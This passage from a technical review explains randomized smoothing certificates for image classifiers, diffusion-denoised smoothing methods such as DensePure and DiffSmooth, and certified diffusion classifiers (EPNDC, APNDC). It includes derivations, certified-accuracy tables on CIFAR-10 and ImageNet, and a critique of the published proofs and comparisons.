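With only two classes this becomes $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, and the proof is easy to picture. The noisy copies form a cloud around $x$, and a perturbation $\delta$ shifts the whole cloud. All we know about $f$ is that it answers A on a fraction $p_A$ of the original cloud. The worst case is a classifier whose wrong answers all lie on the side towards which the cloud moves, beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$. That boundary is $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ away from $x$. After the shift, the probability of A is still

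$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big)$$

and this exceeds one half until the centre of the cloud reaches the boundary. For example, if $\sigma=0.25$ and $p_A=0.9$, the radius is 0.32, and a perturbation of length 0.2 leaves A with at least 68% of the votes. No proof can give a larger radius from the vote probabilities alone, because the flat-boundary classifier is consistent with them and its label changes just beyond $R$.

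Cohen and colleagues note that the theorem also follows from a Lipschitz bound that other researchers published soon afterwards. For any $f$, the quantity $\Phi^{-1}(P(f(x+\varepsilon)=c))$ changes by at most $1/\sigma$ per unit of change in $x$. This Lipschitz constant depends only on the noise level $\sigma$, so the network's weights need no constraint.

Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so the certification procedure estimates it. It classifies a small batch of noisy copies of the input, 100 in Cohen and colleagues' experiments, and takes the most frequent label as its candidate. It then classifies a much larger batch of $n$ new copies and computes a lower confidence limit $\underline{p_A}$ from the candidate's share of the predictions. Reusing the first batch would bias the estimate upward, because the candidate's lead there may have been partly due to chance. If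 $\underline{p_A}$ is above one half, the procedure returns the label with radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p_A})$; otherwise it abstains.

Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 noisy copies get the same label at $\sigma=0.25$. With an error rate of 0.001, the lower limit on that label's probability is about 0.89, which gives a certified radius of 0.31. The radius would be 0.32 if the probability were known to be 0.9.

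This procedure assigns all the votes that A did not win to a single rival, which underestimates the radius when those votes are spread over many classes. If A has 60% of the votes and the runner-up has 10%, the full formula gives a radius of $0.77\sigma$, three times the $0.25\sigma$ from the simplified one. The full formula requires confidence limits that hold for all the rivals at once. The standard method divides the error rate by the number of classes, which widens every limit. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) reduces the effective number of classes in this correction to between three and five on ImageNet, without extra computation.

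### Which classifier the certificate covers

The guarantee applies to $g$, the classifier that uses the vote. A tiny perturbation of a single image may still change the output of the base classifier $f$, so deploying $f$ without the noise and the vote provides no certificate.

The guarantee also holds only with a stated confidence. At an error rate of $\alpha=0.001$, the procedure has at most a 0.1% chance, for each image, of returning a radius within which $g$ is not stable. Reducing $\alpha$ shrinks the radius only slightly. With 10,000 unanimous votes at $\sigma=0.25$, lowering $\alpha$ to one in a million reduces the radius from 0.80 to 0.75.

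The program has to estimate the winner of the vote again at prediction time. Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure abstains when the two leading labels are too close, so that it returns a label other than $g(x)$ with probability at most $\alpha$. On ImageNet at $\sigma=0.25$, it abstained on 12% of images when it used 100 votes and on 1% when it used 10,000. An attacker can exploit this rule with a perturbation slightly shorter than the certified radius, which cannot change the true winner but can make the vote so close that the program usually abstains.

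### The ceiling set by the number of votes

Even a unanimous vote does not prove that $p_A$ equals 1. If all $n$ noisy copies get the same label, the lower confidence limit is $\alpha^{1/n}$, so no certified radius can exceed

$$R_{\max}=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\alpha^{1/n}\big)$$

With $\alpha=0.001$ this gives the following ceilings.

| Votes $n$ | Limit on $p_A$ | $\sigma=0.25$ | $\sigma=0.5$ | $\sigma=1.0$ |
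|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 0.62 | 1.23 | 2.46 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 3.20 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 0.95 | 1.91 | 3.81 |

Each tenfold increase in votes adds less to the maximum certifiable radius than the one before. Certifying a radius of 1.0 at $\sigma=0.25$ would take about 218,000 votes, all for the same class. Raising the noise level increases the maximum radius much faster but also makes the images harder to recognise.

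The ceiling explains why certified accuracy at a fixed noise level suddenly drops to zero. For example, in *DiffSmooth*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) report a classifier at $\sigma=0.25$ that certified 57.0% of CIFAR-10 test images at radius 0.75 and none at 1.0. They used 100,000 votes per image, so they could not certify any radius of 0.95 or more, however robust the classifier was.

### One denoising step before an ordinary classifier

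A classifier trained only on clean photographs does badly on noisy ones, so Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifier on noisy images and certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet at l2 radius 0.5. Denoised smoothing instead puts a denoiser in front of an existing classifier and treats the two together as $f$. An early version with a purpose-built denoiser certified only 33% at the same radius.

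Diffusion models are trained denoisers already. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2023), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, combined a public diffusion model with a public classifier and retrained neither. The only adjustment is to match the two kinds of noise. Smoothing adds noise to an image at full brightness, whereas these diffusion models shrink the image as they add noise, so that $x_t=\sqrt{a_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-a_t}\,\varepsilon$ with $a_t$ falling from 1 towards 0. Multiplying the smoothed image by $\sqrt{a_t}$ gives the right input if

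$$\sigma^2=\frac{1-a_t}{a_t}$$

For each vote, the program adds noise, finds the step $t$ that satisfies this equation, rescales the noisy image, runs the denoiser once and classifies the result. These diffusion models use brightness values from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1, which doubles all distances. Noise of 0.25 on the usual scale is therefore 0.5 on theirs, which corresponds to $a_t=0.8$. A radius computed on their scale must be halved to convert it to the usual scale, or the reported radius will be twice the proven one.

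On ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues combined a 552-million-parameter diffusion model with BEiT, a large classifier with 88.6% accuracy on clean images. With 10,000 votes for each of 1,000 test images, they certified 71.1% of the images at l2 radius 0.5, compared with 57% for the best earlier method. On the full CIFAR-10 test set, with 100,000 votes per image, they certified 63.0% at the same radius.

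Diffusion models usually generate images by removing noise over many steps, but running the denoiser only once works better here. The usual sampler adds fresh noise at each step, which leads the model to fill in details that the original image did not contain. At $\sigma=1.0$, Carlini and colleagues show that many steps can produce a sharp, realistic image of a different object, while a single step gives a blurry image that the classifier recognises more often.

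Randomness seems to hurt accuracy more than the number of steps does. A deterministic sampler, which adds no fresh noise, evaluates the denoiser 35 times but did better than a single denoising step. On CIFAR-10 images at $\sigma=1.0$, one classifier labeled 35.8% correctly after a single step and 53.8% after the deterministic sampler. A stronger classifier gained only 3.2 points, from 50.8% to 54.0%.

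They also tested why a diffusion model does better than a denoiser built for one noise level. A model trained only on noise of 0.5 gave 60.1% accuracy on denoised CIFAR-10 images at that level, while standard training over all noise levels gave 72.3%. Learning to remove other amounts of noise therefore improves the denoiser even at the one level smoothing uses.

### DensePure: many denoised versions and an inner vote

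Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *DensePure*, kept the random sampler and outvoted its mistakes. They analyse an ideal diffusion model that starts from a perturbed image $x_a$ and removes noise of level $\sigma$. The clean image $x$ that it returns is random, with density proportional to

$$p(x)\,\exp\Big(-\frac{\|x-x_a\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)$$

Given a noisy input, the diffusion model defines a distribution that favors images that are both common in the data and close to the input. A single denoising step returns roughly the average of this distribution, which is why its output is blurry. A full denoising run returns one sample from the distribution, which is sharp but may show the wrong class.

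This density gives a condition for recovery. Let $x_0$ be an image of the right class and $x_1$ one of a wrong class. The right image has the higher density as long as

$$(x_a-x_0)^\top(x_1-x_0)\;<\;\tfrac12\|x_1-x_0\|_2^2+\sigma^2\log\frac{p(x_0)}{p(x_1)}$$

If the two images are 2 apart and equally probable, a perturbation towards $x_1$ can be up to 1 long, half the distance between them. If $\sigma=0.5$ and $x_0$ is about 55 times as probable as $x_1$, the limit grows to 1.5. Every image of the right class contributes such a region, and together the regions can cover more than the one around $x_0$ alone. This suggests why a good model of $p(x)$ should help, but the analysis assumes an exact diffusion model, and the certified radius still comes from the votes, not from this analysis.

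For each noisy copy, DensePure runs a ten-step sampler 40 times with different random seeds. The classifier labels all 40 results, and their majority label becomes one vote in the outer count. The smoothing theorem holds for random $f$, so the certificate remains valid.

The inner vote enlarges the radius by making a moderate majority larger. If there are two candidate labels and each run gives the right one with probability 0.7, whichever noisy copy it starts from, a majority of five runs is right with probability 0.84. At $\sigma=0.25$, this raises the radius from 0.13 to 0.25. The vote hurts hard images, because if each run is right with probability 0.3, the majority is right with probability only 0.16. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) reports both effects on 250 ImageNet images at noise levels from 1.0 to 2.0. Going from one inner vote to five raised certified accuracy and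 lowered clean accuracy for both DensePure and the paper's own method.

With the same ImageNet models as Carlini and colleagues, DensePure reached a certified accuracy of 77.8% at radius 0.5 and 67.0% at 1.0. Xiao and colleagues also reran the one-step method and got 74.0% at radius 0.5, compared with the published 71.1%. The gain from repeated denoising at that radius may therefore be closer to four points than seven. The gain was larger with weaker classifiers. With a convolutional network on ImageNet, repeated denoising raised certified accuracy at radius 0.75 from 48% to 61%.

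The drawback is that forty runs of ten steps require 400 denoiser evaluations per noisy copy, whereas the method of Carlini and colleagues requires one.

### DiffSmooth: a little noise after the denoiser

Zhang and colleagues looked for a faster way to make the votes more consistent. They took 553 seconds to denoise 10,000 noisy copies of one ImageNet photograph once each, but only 11 seconds to classify the results with a medium-sized network. Extra classifications therefore take much less time than extra denoising.

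DiffSmooth denoises each noisy copy in one step, makes 21 copies of the result and adds a small amount of new noise to each. A classifier trained on noisy images then labels them, and the label with the highest average confidence becomes one vote. Zhang and colleagues call this local smoothing. The local noise is never stronger than the noise used for the certificate.

Both the new noise and the denoiser are necessary. A classifier trained on noisy images does poorly on denoised ones unless some noise is put back. Local smoothing raised the certified accuracy of a noise-trained BEiT on ImageNet at radius 0.5 from 60.2% to 77.2%. Without the denoiser, the extra noise only damages an image that is already noisy. In one ImageNet test at $\sigma=0.5$, adding noise without denoising cut certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 45.2% to between 1.6% and 23.8%, depending on the strength of the added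 noise.

The experiments used 500 test images from each dataset, with 10,000 votes per image on ImageNet and 100,000 on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues also ran a version with 2,000 votes and five local copies, which needs as many classifications as Carlini and colleagues' method but a fifth as much denoising. This version still certified 75.6% of the ImageNet images at radius 0.5.

The table gives certified accuracy in percent at several l2 radii. Each figure uses the noise level that works best at that radius, so no single classifier achieves a whole row.

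| Method | ImageNet 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | CIFAR-10 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 49 | 37 | 19 | 12 | 61 | 43 | 32 | 22 |
| Noise-trained BEiT, no denoiser | 70.2 | 51.8 | 32.0 | 17.0 | – | – | – | – |
| Carlini and colleagues | 71.1 | 54.3 | 29.5 | 13.1 | 76.7 | 63.0 | 45.3 | 32.1 |
| DensePure | 77.8 | 67.0 | 42.2 | 25.8 | 76.6 | 64.6 | 50.4 | 37.4 |
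| DiffSmooth | 77.2 | 63.2 | 37.6 | 24.8 | 76.2 | 65.6 | 57.0 | 43.6 |

DensePure leads on ImageNet at every radius shown, but its lead at radius 0.5 is too small to matter, since an accuracy near 77% measured on 500 images has a standard error of almost two percentage points. Zhang and colleagues describe their DiffSmooth results as the state of the art, but their comparison tables omit DensePure. On CIFAR-10, DiffSmooth is clearly ahead at the two larger radii, though its classifier there was trained adversarially and with extra data.

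Certified accuracy at radius 1.0 is higher on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, even though ImageNet has a hundred times as many classes. Larger images tolerate more noise. Averaging each 4 by 4 block of a 224 by 224 photograph reduces the noise's standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.125 and leaves the main shapes visible.

### The classifier still decides

In all three diffusion methods, the generative model only cleans the input, and a discriminative model chooses the label. No step computes $p(x\mid y)$, so the certificate provides no evidence that generative classifiers are robust and does not bound how much a likelihood can change. It does cover the denoiser and classifier together against every attack within the radius, a guarantee that the purification defences described earlier lacked.

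The system's accuracy depends heavily on the classifier. The noise-trained BEiT in the table uses no diffusion model, yet it comes within a point of Carlini and colleagues' result at radius 0.5 and exceeds it at 2.0 and 3.0. With the older ResNet-50 classifier, Zhang and colleagues found that one-step denoising certified 49.0% of images at radius 0.5, while training on noise certified 48.6%. So most of the 14-point improvement in 2023 seems to come from a stronger classifier, and the single denoising step mainly saves the work of retraining that classifier on noise. DensePure and DiffSmooth add robustness beyond what one-step denoising provides.

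The classifier also can't recover what the denoiser has removed or replaced. If strong noise hides a dog and the denoiser returns a convincing cat, even a perfect classifier will label the image "cat". Carlini and colleagues suspect that this is why their method's advantage disappears at large radii.

The denoiser does not depend on the task, so the final classifier is easy to replace. *Beyond Classification* (2025) puts the same denoising step in front of a general-purpose vision model and tests the combination on other tasks, at several noise levels and under attack.

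### Results since 2025

Recent work has focused on the mismatch between denoised images and the clean images the classifier was trained on. Carlini and colleagues had already found that fine-tuning a CIFAR-10 classifier on denoised images raised its certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 26.1% to 36.4%. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) traces the mismatch to errors in the denoiser's estimate of the noise. Its method trains the classifier against adversarially chosen errors of this kind, and the paper claims the best certified l2 results so far on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

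If that claim is right, the current records are higher than the figures in the table, which are best read as lower limits. One CIFAR-10 column is already out of date, because a 2026 comparison by Emmanouilidis and colleagues includes an earlier method with 81.0% at radius 0.25. Their own Gaussian mixture classifier scores higher at radius 0.5 than any smoothed result here, but its radii are estimated rather than proven.

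## Certifying a diffusion classifier

The denoising methods in the previous section use a conventional classifier to label the image. A diffusion classifier uses the diffusion model itself, so certifying its label certifies a generative classifier. In 2024, Chen and colleagues proved two kinds of certificate for diffusion classifiers. One bounds the classifier's Lipschitz constant and gives very small radii. The other uses randomized smoothing, which first required them to build a diffusion classifier that can score noisy images.

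### Scoring a class by its denoising error

A diffusion classifier scores each class by how well the network, given that class's label, recovers the image from Gaussian noise over many noise draws and noise levels. It then picks the class with the lowest error. The label "dog" should help the network recover a dog from the noise and mislead it if the picture shows a cat. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) gives a clear summary of the procedure.

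For an image with $D$ pixel values and a model with $T$ noise levels, the score is

$$s_y(x)=-\frac{1}{DT}\sum_{t=1}^{T}w_t\,\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\|h(x+\sigma_t\varepsilon,\sigma_t,y)-x\|_2^2$$

and Bayes' rule with equally common classes gives

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{s_y(x)}}{\sum_c e^{s_c(x)}}$$

The factor $1/(DT)$ turns the sum into a mean squared error. It doesn't affect which class is predicted, but on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 noise levels it divides the ELBO by about three million. The resulting probabilities are much closer together than those Bayes' rule would give from the undivided ELBOs.

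The classifier's accuracy depends strongly on the weights $w_t$. With the ELBO weights, which are proportional to $1/\sigma_t^3$ when the noise levels are evenly spaced, it labelled only 44.5% of 512 clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. Equal weights gave 85.8%, and the weights used to train the diffusion model gave 94.9%. The ELBO weights probably do worse because they give a noise level of 0.01 a million times the weight of a noise level of 1. At 0.01 the image is almost intact, so the label hardly affects the network's prediction and the errors for different classes are nearly equal.

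The classifier used in practice therefore compares reweighted denoising errors. These scores are no longer lower bounds on the log-likelihoods, but a proof about the predicted label can still use them.

### Why averaging over noise limits the slope

The gradient of a neural network can be very large, because a tiny change in the input may flip the output. But the diffusion classifier computes each score by averaging over noisy copies of the input, which smooths out these jumps.

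Take a function that jumps from 0 to 1 at some brightness. Averaged over Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, it becomes an S-shaped curve whose slope never exceeds about $0.4/\sigma$. The same holds for any function $F$ with values between 0 and 1, because

$$\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon[F(x+\sigma\varepsilon)]=\int F(u)\,\mathcal N(u;x,\sigma^2I)\,du$$

On the right-hand side, $x$ appears only in the Gaussian density. Differentiating with respect to $x$ therefore requires the derivative of the density, which is known, but not the derivative of $F$. The network only needs bounded outputs, and clipping its output pixels to the range 0 to 1 ensures this.

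The image also enters the score a second time, as the target of the comparison. Moving the target changes the squared error at a rate of twice the difference between the image and its reconstruction, and this too is bounded when all pixels lie between 0 and 1. Adding the two contributions, Chen and colleagues limit the slope of every class's score to

$$K=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{w_t}{\sigma_t}\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}+\frac{2}{\sqrt D}\Big)$$

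Theorem 3.1 turns this into a limit on the class probabilities:

$$|p(y\mid x+\delta)-p(y\mid x)|\;\le\;\frac{K}{2\sqrt2}\,\|\delta\|_2$$

Let $\underline{p_A}$ be a lower limit on the probability of the top class for the clean image, and $\overline{p_B}$ an upper limit on that of the runner-up. The label is safe while each of the two moves by less than half the gap, so the certified radius is

$$R=\frac{\sqrt2\,(\underline{p_A}-\overline{p_B})}{K}$$

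The printed proof contains two errors. First, it divides the target's contribution by $\sigma_t$, although moving the target has the same effect at every noise level. This makes $K$ too small for noise levels above 1. Second, it uses a factor of $1/(2\sqrt2)$ when converting scores to probabilities, where the chain rule gives $1/2$. The proof also uses $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ for a slope that the paper's appendix shows to be half as large. For images of CIFAR-10's size, this overestimate more than compensates for both errors as long as the noise levels stay below about 5, so the printed theorem is true in that range.

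### A ceiling of 0.39 and an average of 0.156

If the classifier were completely certain, with $\underline{p_A}=1$ and $\overline{p_B}=0$, the formula would give a radius of about 0.39, the ceiling mentioned earlier. With the classifier's ordinary weights, the average radius was only 0.0002. Chen and colleagues raised it to 0.009 by using equal weights, and to 0.156 by also dropping every noise level up to 0.5.

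Heavier noise helps because $K$ contains $w_t/\sigma_t$, so a high noise level adds less to the slope than a low one with the same weight. This strengthens the proof, but Chen and colleagues suspect that it reduces the classifier's true robustness, since the network then receives only very noisy copies of the input.

Comparing the scores directly, as was done in the experiments, gives a radius of half the gap between the two best scores, divided by $K$. Suppose a classifier uses a single noise level of 0.5 with weight 1, and the mean squared error is 0.010 under the right label and 0.013 under the best rival. Then $K$ is about 1.67 and the radius is $0.003/(2\times1.67)\approx0.0009$. The radius is small because the two labels lead to similar reconstructions, which makes the gap small compared with $K$, the steepest possible slope.

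Chen and colleagues stress that $K$ is small and hardly depends on image size, which they take as a sign of inherent robustness. I think this is weak evidence. $K$ is small because the score divides the squared error by $D$, and that division shrinks the gap between the classes by the same factor.

Most of the weakness comes from applying one worst-case slope to the whole path from the clean image to the perturbed one, as if every step lowered the right class and raised the rival at the maximum rate. Randomized smoothing shows how much this can shrink the certified radius. The share of noisy copies that receive the top label can fall quickly only when the vote is close. At $\sigma=1$, its steepest possible slope is 0.40 when the share is 50% and 0.027 when it is 99%. A proof that uses 0.40 throughout cannot certify a radius above 1.25, even for a unanimous vote. A proof that follows the changing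 slope certifies a radius of 2.33 for a share of 99% and 3.09 for 99.9%, and the radius has no upper limit.

Measured gradients also suggest that the bound is loose. Chen and colleagues searched the CIFAR-10 test set for the steepest slope and found none above 0.02, whereas a ceiling of 0.39 corresponds to a slope of 1.28. A search can miss steeper slopes, so the measurement can't replace the bound.

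### Scoring an image that is already noisy

Smoothing would allow the slope to vary, but it needs a base classifier that can label noisy images. The ordinary diffusion classifier is a poor choice because it treats its input as a clean image and checks how well the network recovers it. If the input contains noise, the network removes that noise, and every class gets a large error.

What the classifier needs is the likelihood of the noisy image itself. A diffusion model provides one at every noise level, because stopping the generation process early yields noisy images with a definite distribution. Let $\tau$ be the step whose noise level $\sigma_\tau$ matches the noise used for smoothing, and $x_\tau$ the noisy image. Chen and colleagues derived an ELBO for it:

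$$\log p(x_\tau\mid y)\;\ge\;-\sum_{t>\tau}w_t^{(\tau)}\,\mathbb{E}\big\|m_t-\mu_t(y)\big\|_2^2+C$$

For each term, the program adds more noise to $x_\tau$ until it reaches level $t+1$, then compares two estimates of the slightly cleaner image at level $t$. The estimate $m_t$ uses the known starting point $x_\tau$:

$$m_t=\frac{(\sigma_{t+1}^2-\sigma_t^2)\,x_\tau+(\sigma_t^2-\sigma_\tau^2)\,x_{t+1}}{\sigma_{t+1}^2-\sigma_\tau^2}$$

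The estimate $\mu_t(y)$ is the diffusion model's own, for which the network sees only the noisier image and the label:

$$\mu_t(y)=\frac{(\sigma_{t+1}^2-\sigma_t^2)\,h(x_{t+1},\sigma_{t+1},y)+\sigma_t^2\,x_{t+1}}{\sigma_{t+1}^2}$$

A class scores well if its label helps the model predict the step back towards $x_\tau$. When $\sigma_\tau=0$, the formula reduces to the ordinary ELBO. Chen and colleagues call the classifier that uses this formula the Exact Posterior Noised Diffusion Classifier (EPNDC), because $m_t$ is the mean of the exact distribution of the cleaner image given the two noisy ones.

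Its theoretical weights again work badly. At $\sigma=0.25$ they gave an accuracy of 67.5%, and ignoring all noise levels up to 1 raised this to 82.8%. Chen and colleagues compared the weights on the same 512 images used for the final test, which may slightly overstate the accuracy of the chosen version. They could not derive the best weights and left the problem open.

### Approximating the posterior

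The second version, the Approximated Posterior Noised Diffusion Classifier (APNDC), starts by denoising $x_\tau$ once without a label. It then treats the result $\hat x=h(x_\tau,\sigma_\tau)$ as if it were the clean image and scores each class by

$$-\sum_{t>\tau}w_t\,\|h(x_t,\sigma_t,y)-\hat x\|_2^2$$

This is nearly the ordinary diffusion classifier's score, with $\hat x$ as the target and only the noise levels above $\tau$ in the sum.

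For a given $\hat x$, the APNDC score is a lower bound on the average log-likelihood of all the noisy images that could be made from it at level $\tau$. APNDC thus in effect averages the scores of many noisy images with the same content, whereas EPNDC scores only the one it received. Chen and colleagues therefore describe APNDC as an ensemble of EPNDCs that needs only one more network evaluation.

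The noise-free target may be another advantage. In the exact version, $m_t$ includes part of the random noise in $x_\tau$, which no label can help the network predict.

Chen and colleagues tried a simpler method, which denoises the image and passes it to an ordinary diffusion classifier. It certified 53.1% of CIFAR-10 images at l2 radius 0.5, compared with 68.8% for APNDC with 100 noise levels. The ordinary classifier also uses noise levels below $\tau$, where details that the denoiser has removed or added may distort the comparison between classes, but Chen and colleagues didn't test this explanation for the gap.

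### A poor likelihood estimate costs accuracy, not validity

The scores are no longer bounds on likelihoods, because the weights come from training and APNDC replaces one distribution with another. Its derivation adds the further noise to $\hat x$, but the method as described in the paper adds it to $x_\tau$. The derivation of the exact version also treats the likelihood of the last denoising step as a constant, although that likelihood depends on the class.

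The certificate remains valid even if the likelihood estimate is poor, because the smoothing theorem holds for any function that assigns labels to noisy images. With a poor estimate, the classifier mislabels more of the noisy copies, so the certified radius shrinks or the procedure abstains.

The vote shares still need the usual statistical correction. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) warns that the radius may be too large without it. Chen and colleagues apply the correction with an error rate of 0.001.

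The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier. Chen and colleagues recommend the ordinary diffusion classifier for practical use because it uses both nearly clean and very noisy copies of the input and, they believe, is more robust. For that classifier they have only the Lipschitz radius, which doesn't cover the complete defence they tested in 2023. That defence first moved each input towards a region of higher likelihood and then classified the result.

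### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

The table gives certified accuracy in percent at four l2 radii. "Extra data" means the classifier learned from images outside CIFAR-10. The first row shows an ensemble of conventional classifiers trained on noisy images.

| Method | Extra data | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-trained ensemble | no | 70.6 | 60.4 | 52.4 | 38.8 |
| One-step denoising | yes | 76.7 | 63.0 | 45.3 | 32.1 |
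| DensePure | yes | 76.6 | 64.6 | 50.4 | 37.4 |
| DiffSmooth | yes | 76.2 | 65.6 | 57.0 | 43.6 |
| EPNDC, 100 noise levels | no | 77.4 | 60.0 | 35.7 | 24.4 |
| APNDC, 100 noise levels | no | 80.7 | 68.8 | 50.8 | 35.2 |
| APNDC, 1,000 noise levels | no | 82.2 | 70.7 | 54.5 | 38.2 |

APNDC has the best results at the two smaller radii, using a single public diffusion model and no other images. Its clean accuracy was 91.2%, compared with 87.6% for DensePure. Chen and colleagues also claim the best result at radius 0.75, but their comparison leaves out DiffSmooth, which does better at both larger radii. At radius 1.0, the noise-trained ensemble, which uses no diffusion model, does about as well as APNDC.

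How much the leads mean depends on the size of the test. With 512 images, a certified accuracy of 70.7% has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.707\times0.293}{512}}\approx0.020$$

so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 75%. For 82.2%, it runs from about 79% to 85.5%.

The difference between two methods' figures has a larger error than either figure. APNDC leads DensePure by 5.6 points at radius 0.25 and by 6.1 points at 0.5. If DensePure's figures come from a separate sample of similar size, the standard errors of these leads are about 2.5 and 2.9 points. Both leads are then just over two standard errors, and the true lead at radius 0.5 could be between less than one point and almost 12. The lead of 4.1 points at 0.75 could easily be due to chance. Testing both methods on the same images would reduce the error in the difference, but Chen and colleagues took DensePure's figures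 from its paper.

The advantage over one-step denoising is clearer. Carlini and colleagues used the full test set of 10,000 images, so nearly all the sampling error is on APNDC's side, and its lead of 7.7 points at radius 0.5 is more than three standard errors. (Chen and colleagues list only 56.2% for one-step denoising at this radius, below the published 63.0%, which makes the lead look larger than it is.)

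In the most informative comparison, which is in the appendix, Chen and colleagues used their own diffusion model for one-step denoising and a conventional network, a WideResNet, as the classifier. This system certified 76.6%, 59.8% and 41.0% of images at radii 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Using the same diffusion model to choose the label as well raised these figures by about 6, 11 and 13 percentage points. The last two gains are too large to be explained by sampling error. This is good evidence that a generative classifier can label noisy images better than a conventional one, at least one of this kind.

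APNDC also used fewer votes, 10,000 per image instead of the usual 100,000. The number of votes limits the largest radius that can be certified, and using fewer matters most near that limit. At $\sigma=0.25$, an image reaches radius 0.75 only if at most three of the 10,000 votes go to other classes, whereas about 100 could if there were 100,000 votes. More votes might have raised the result at 0.75 considerably.

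### ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels

For ImageNet, Chen and colleagues shrank the photographs to 64 by 64 pixels because they had no class-conditional diffusion model for larger ones. They again used 512 images, but with only 1,000 votes per image. No results had been published at this size, so they trained the competing methods themselves with a ResNet-50 classifier and no extra data. The row for noise-trained classifiers gives the best result from four training methods at each radius.

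| Method | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-trained classifiers | 37.4 | 31.5 | 26.0 | 17.0 |
| One-step denoising | 37.5 | 30.7 | 24.6 | 21.7 |
| DensePure | 35.4 | 29.3 | 26.0 | 18.6 |
| APNDC | 46.3 | 38.3 | 35.2 | 32.8 |

APNDC leads the best competitor by 7 to 11 points. Each difference has a standard error of about three points, so chance is an unlikely explanation, particularly at the larger radii. The result is also notable because the diffusion classifier chose among 1,000 classes with a tenth of the usual votes.

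These figures don't show that APNDC would beat the denoising methods at full resolution, where those methods reached over 70% at radius 0.5 with BEiT, a far stronger classifier than ResNet-50. In this test, neither denoising method was meaningfully better than training on noise at the three smaller radii, though both were ahead at 1.0. Their weaker results with ResNet-50 fit the earlier finding that their success depends heavily on the classifier. A diffusion classifier can't gain accuracy from a stronger classifier in this way, since it has no separate classifier to replace.

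### Sharing noise between classes

The number of network evaluations grows with the number of noise levels and the number of classes. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) points out that the growth with classes applies to generative classifiers in general. Chen and colleagues reduced the number of evaluations due to each factor.

In 2023 experiments, using fewer noise levels reduced accuracy. The denoising error varies a lot between noise draws because some hide more of the picture than others. If each class gets its own draw, the classifier may choose a wrong class just because that class got an easier draw.

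The remedy is to score every class on the same noisy copies. The classifier needs only the differences between the scores, and most of the variation cancels when two classes share a copy. Suppose each error has a standard deviation of 10 and the errors of two classes have a correlation of 0.99 when they share noise. The difference then has a standard deviation of 1.4, rather than the 14 it would have with independent noise, so reaching the same precision takes a hundredth as many samples.

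With shared noise, the ordinary diffusion classifier kept its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with as few as eight noise levels. Certified accuracy is harder to maintain because it depends on near-unanimous votes. Cutting APNDC from 1,000 noise levels to 100 lowered it by 1.5 to 3.7 points, depending on the radius. Chen and colleagues tried reusing one noise draw across different noise levels, but this did not reduce the variance of the differences.

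### Sifting out unlikely classes

On ImageNet, most of the 1,000 classes are obviously wrong for any given image, so fully scoring them all would waste a lot of computation. The sift-and-refine algorithm reduces this waste by eliminating unlikely classes first. During sifting, it computes the denoising error of every remaining class at one noise level, drops each class whose error exceeds the lowest by more than a set threshold, and moves on to the next level. During refining, it adds up the errors of the surviving classes over a separate set of noise levels and picks the class with the lowest total. Difficult images take longer because sifting removes fewer classes, whereas it eliminates most classes immediately for easy images.

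Pruning classes in stages is an older idea. *BiGain* (2026), which speeds up diffusion models used for both generation and classification, credits the original diffusion classifier with a version that keeps a fixed number of classes after each stage. Chen and colleagues tested a similar schedule on ImageNet. It scored all 1,000 classes at two noise levels, the best 400 at three more, the best 80 at another 20 and the best 40 at a final 25. It reached 58.0% accuracy with 5,800 evaluations per noisy image, compared with the 50,000 needed to score every class at all 50 levels. They list this schedule among the techniques that did not help. Unlike a threshold, which adapts to how difficult the image is, a fixed schedule uses the same number of evaluations for every image.

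Sifting may discard the correct class, but the certificate remains valid because the pruned classifier is still a function from noisy images to labels, and the vote counts include its mistakes.

### Work since 2024

Most research on diffusion classifiers since then has been on other topics. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026), a study of their biases, describes work on weighting the noise levels, choosing the noise used for scoring, and learning from a few examples. It finds that this work focuses on accuracy and rarely examines systematic failures.

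Work on robustness has looked for classifiers that need less computation and tested them with attacks. *Efficient Image-to-Image Diffusion Classifier for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) trains a smaller diffusion network to translate each input into an image that stands for its class, so it does not need to compare denoising errors class by class. The paper reports better robustness under attack with less computation than earlier diffusion-based methods. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* instead uses diffusion models only to train a conventional classifier. One reason it gives is that certified defences, including the one by Chen and colleagues, often slow prediction or resist actual attacks less well than adversarial training.

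Most smoothing research still uses a denoiser and a separate classifier. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) builds its base classifiers this way, but allows the noise level to differ between inputs. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) fine-tunes a pretrained vision transformer on denoised images and certifies 40.3% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 1.0, about two percentage points more than APNDC.

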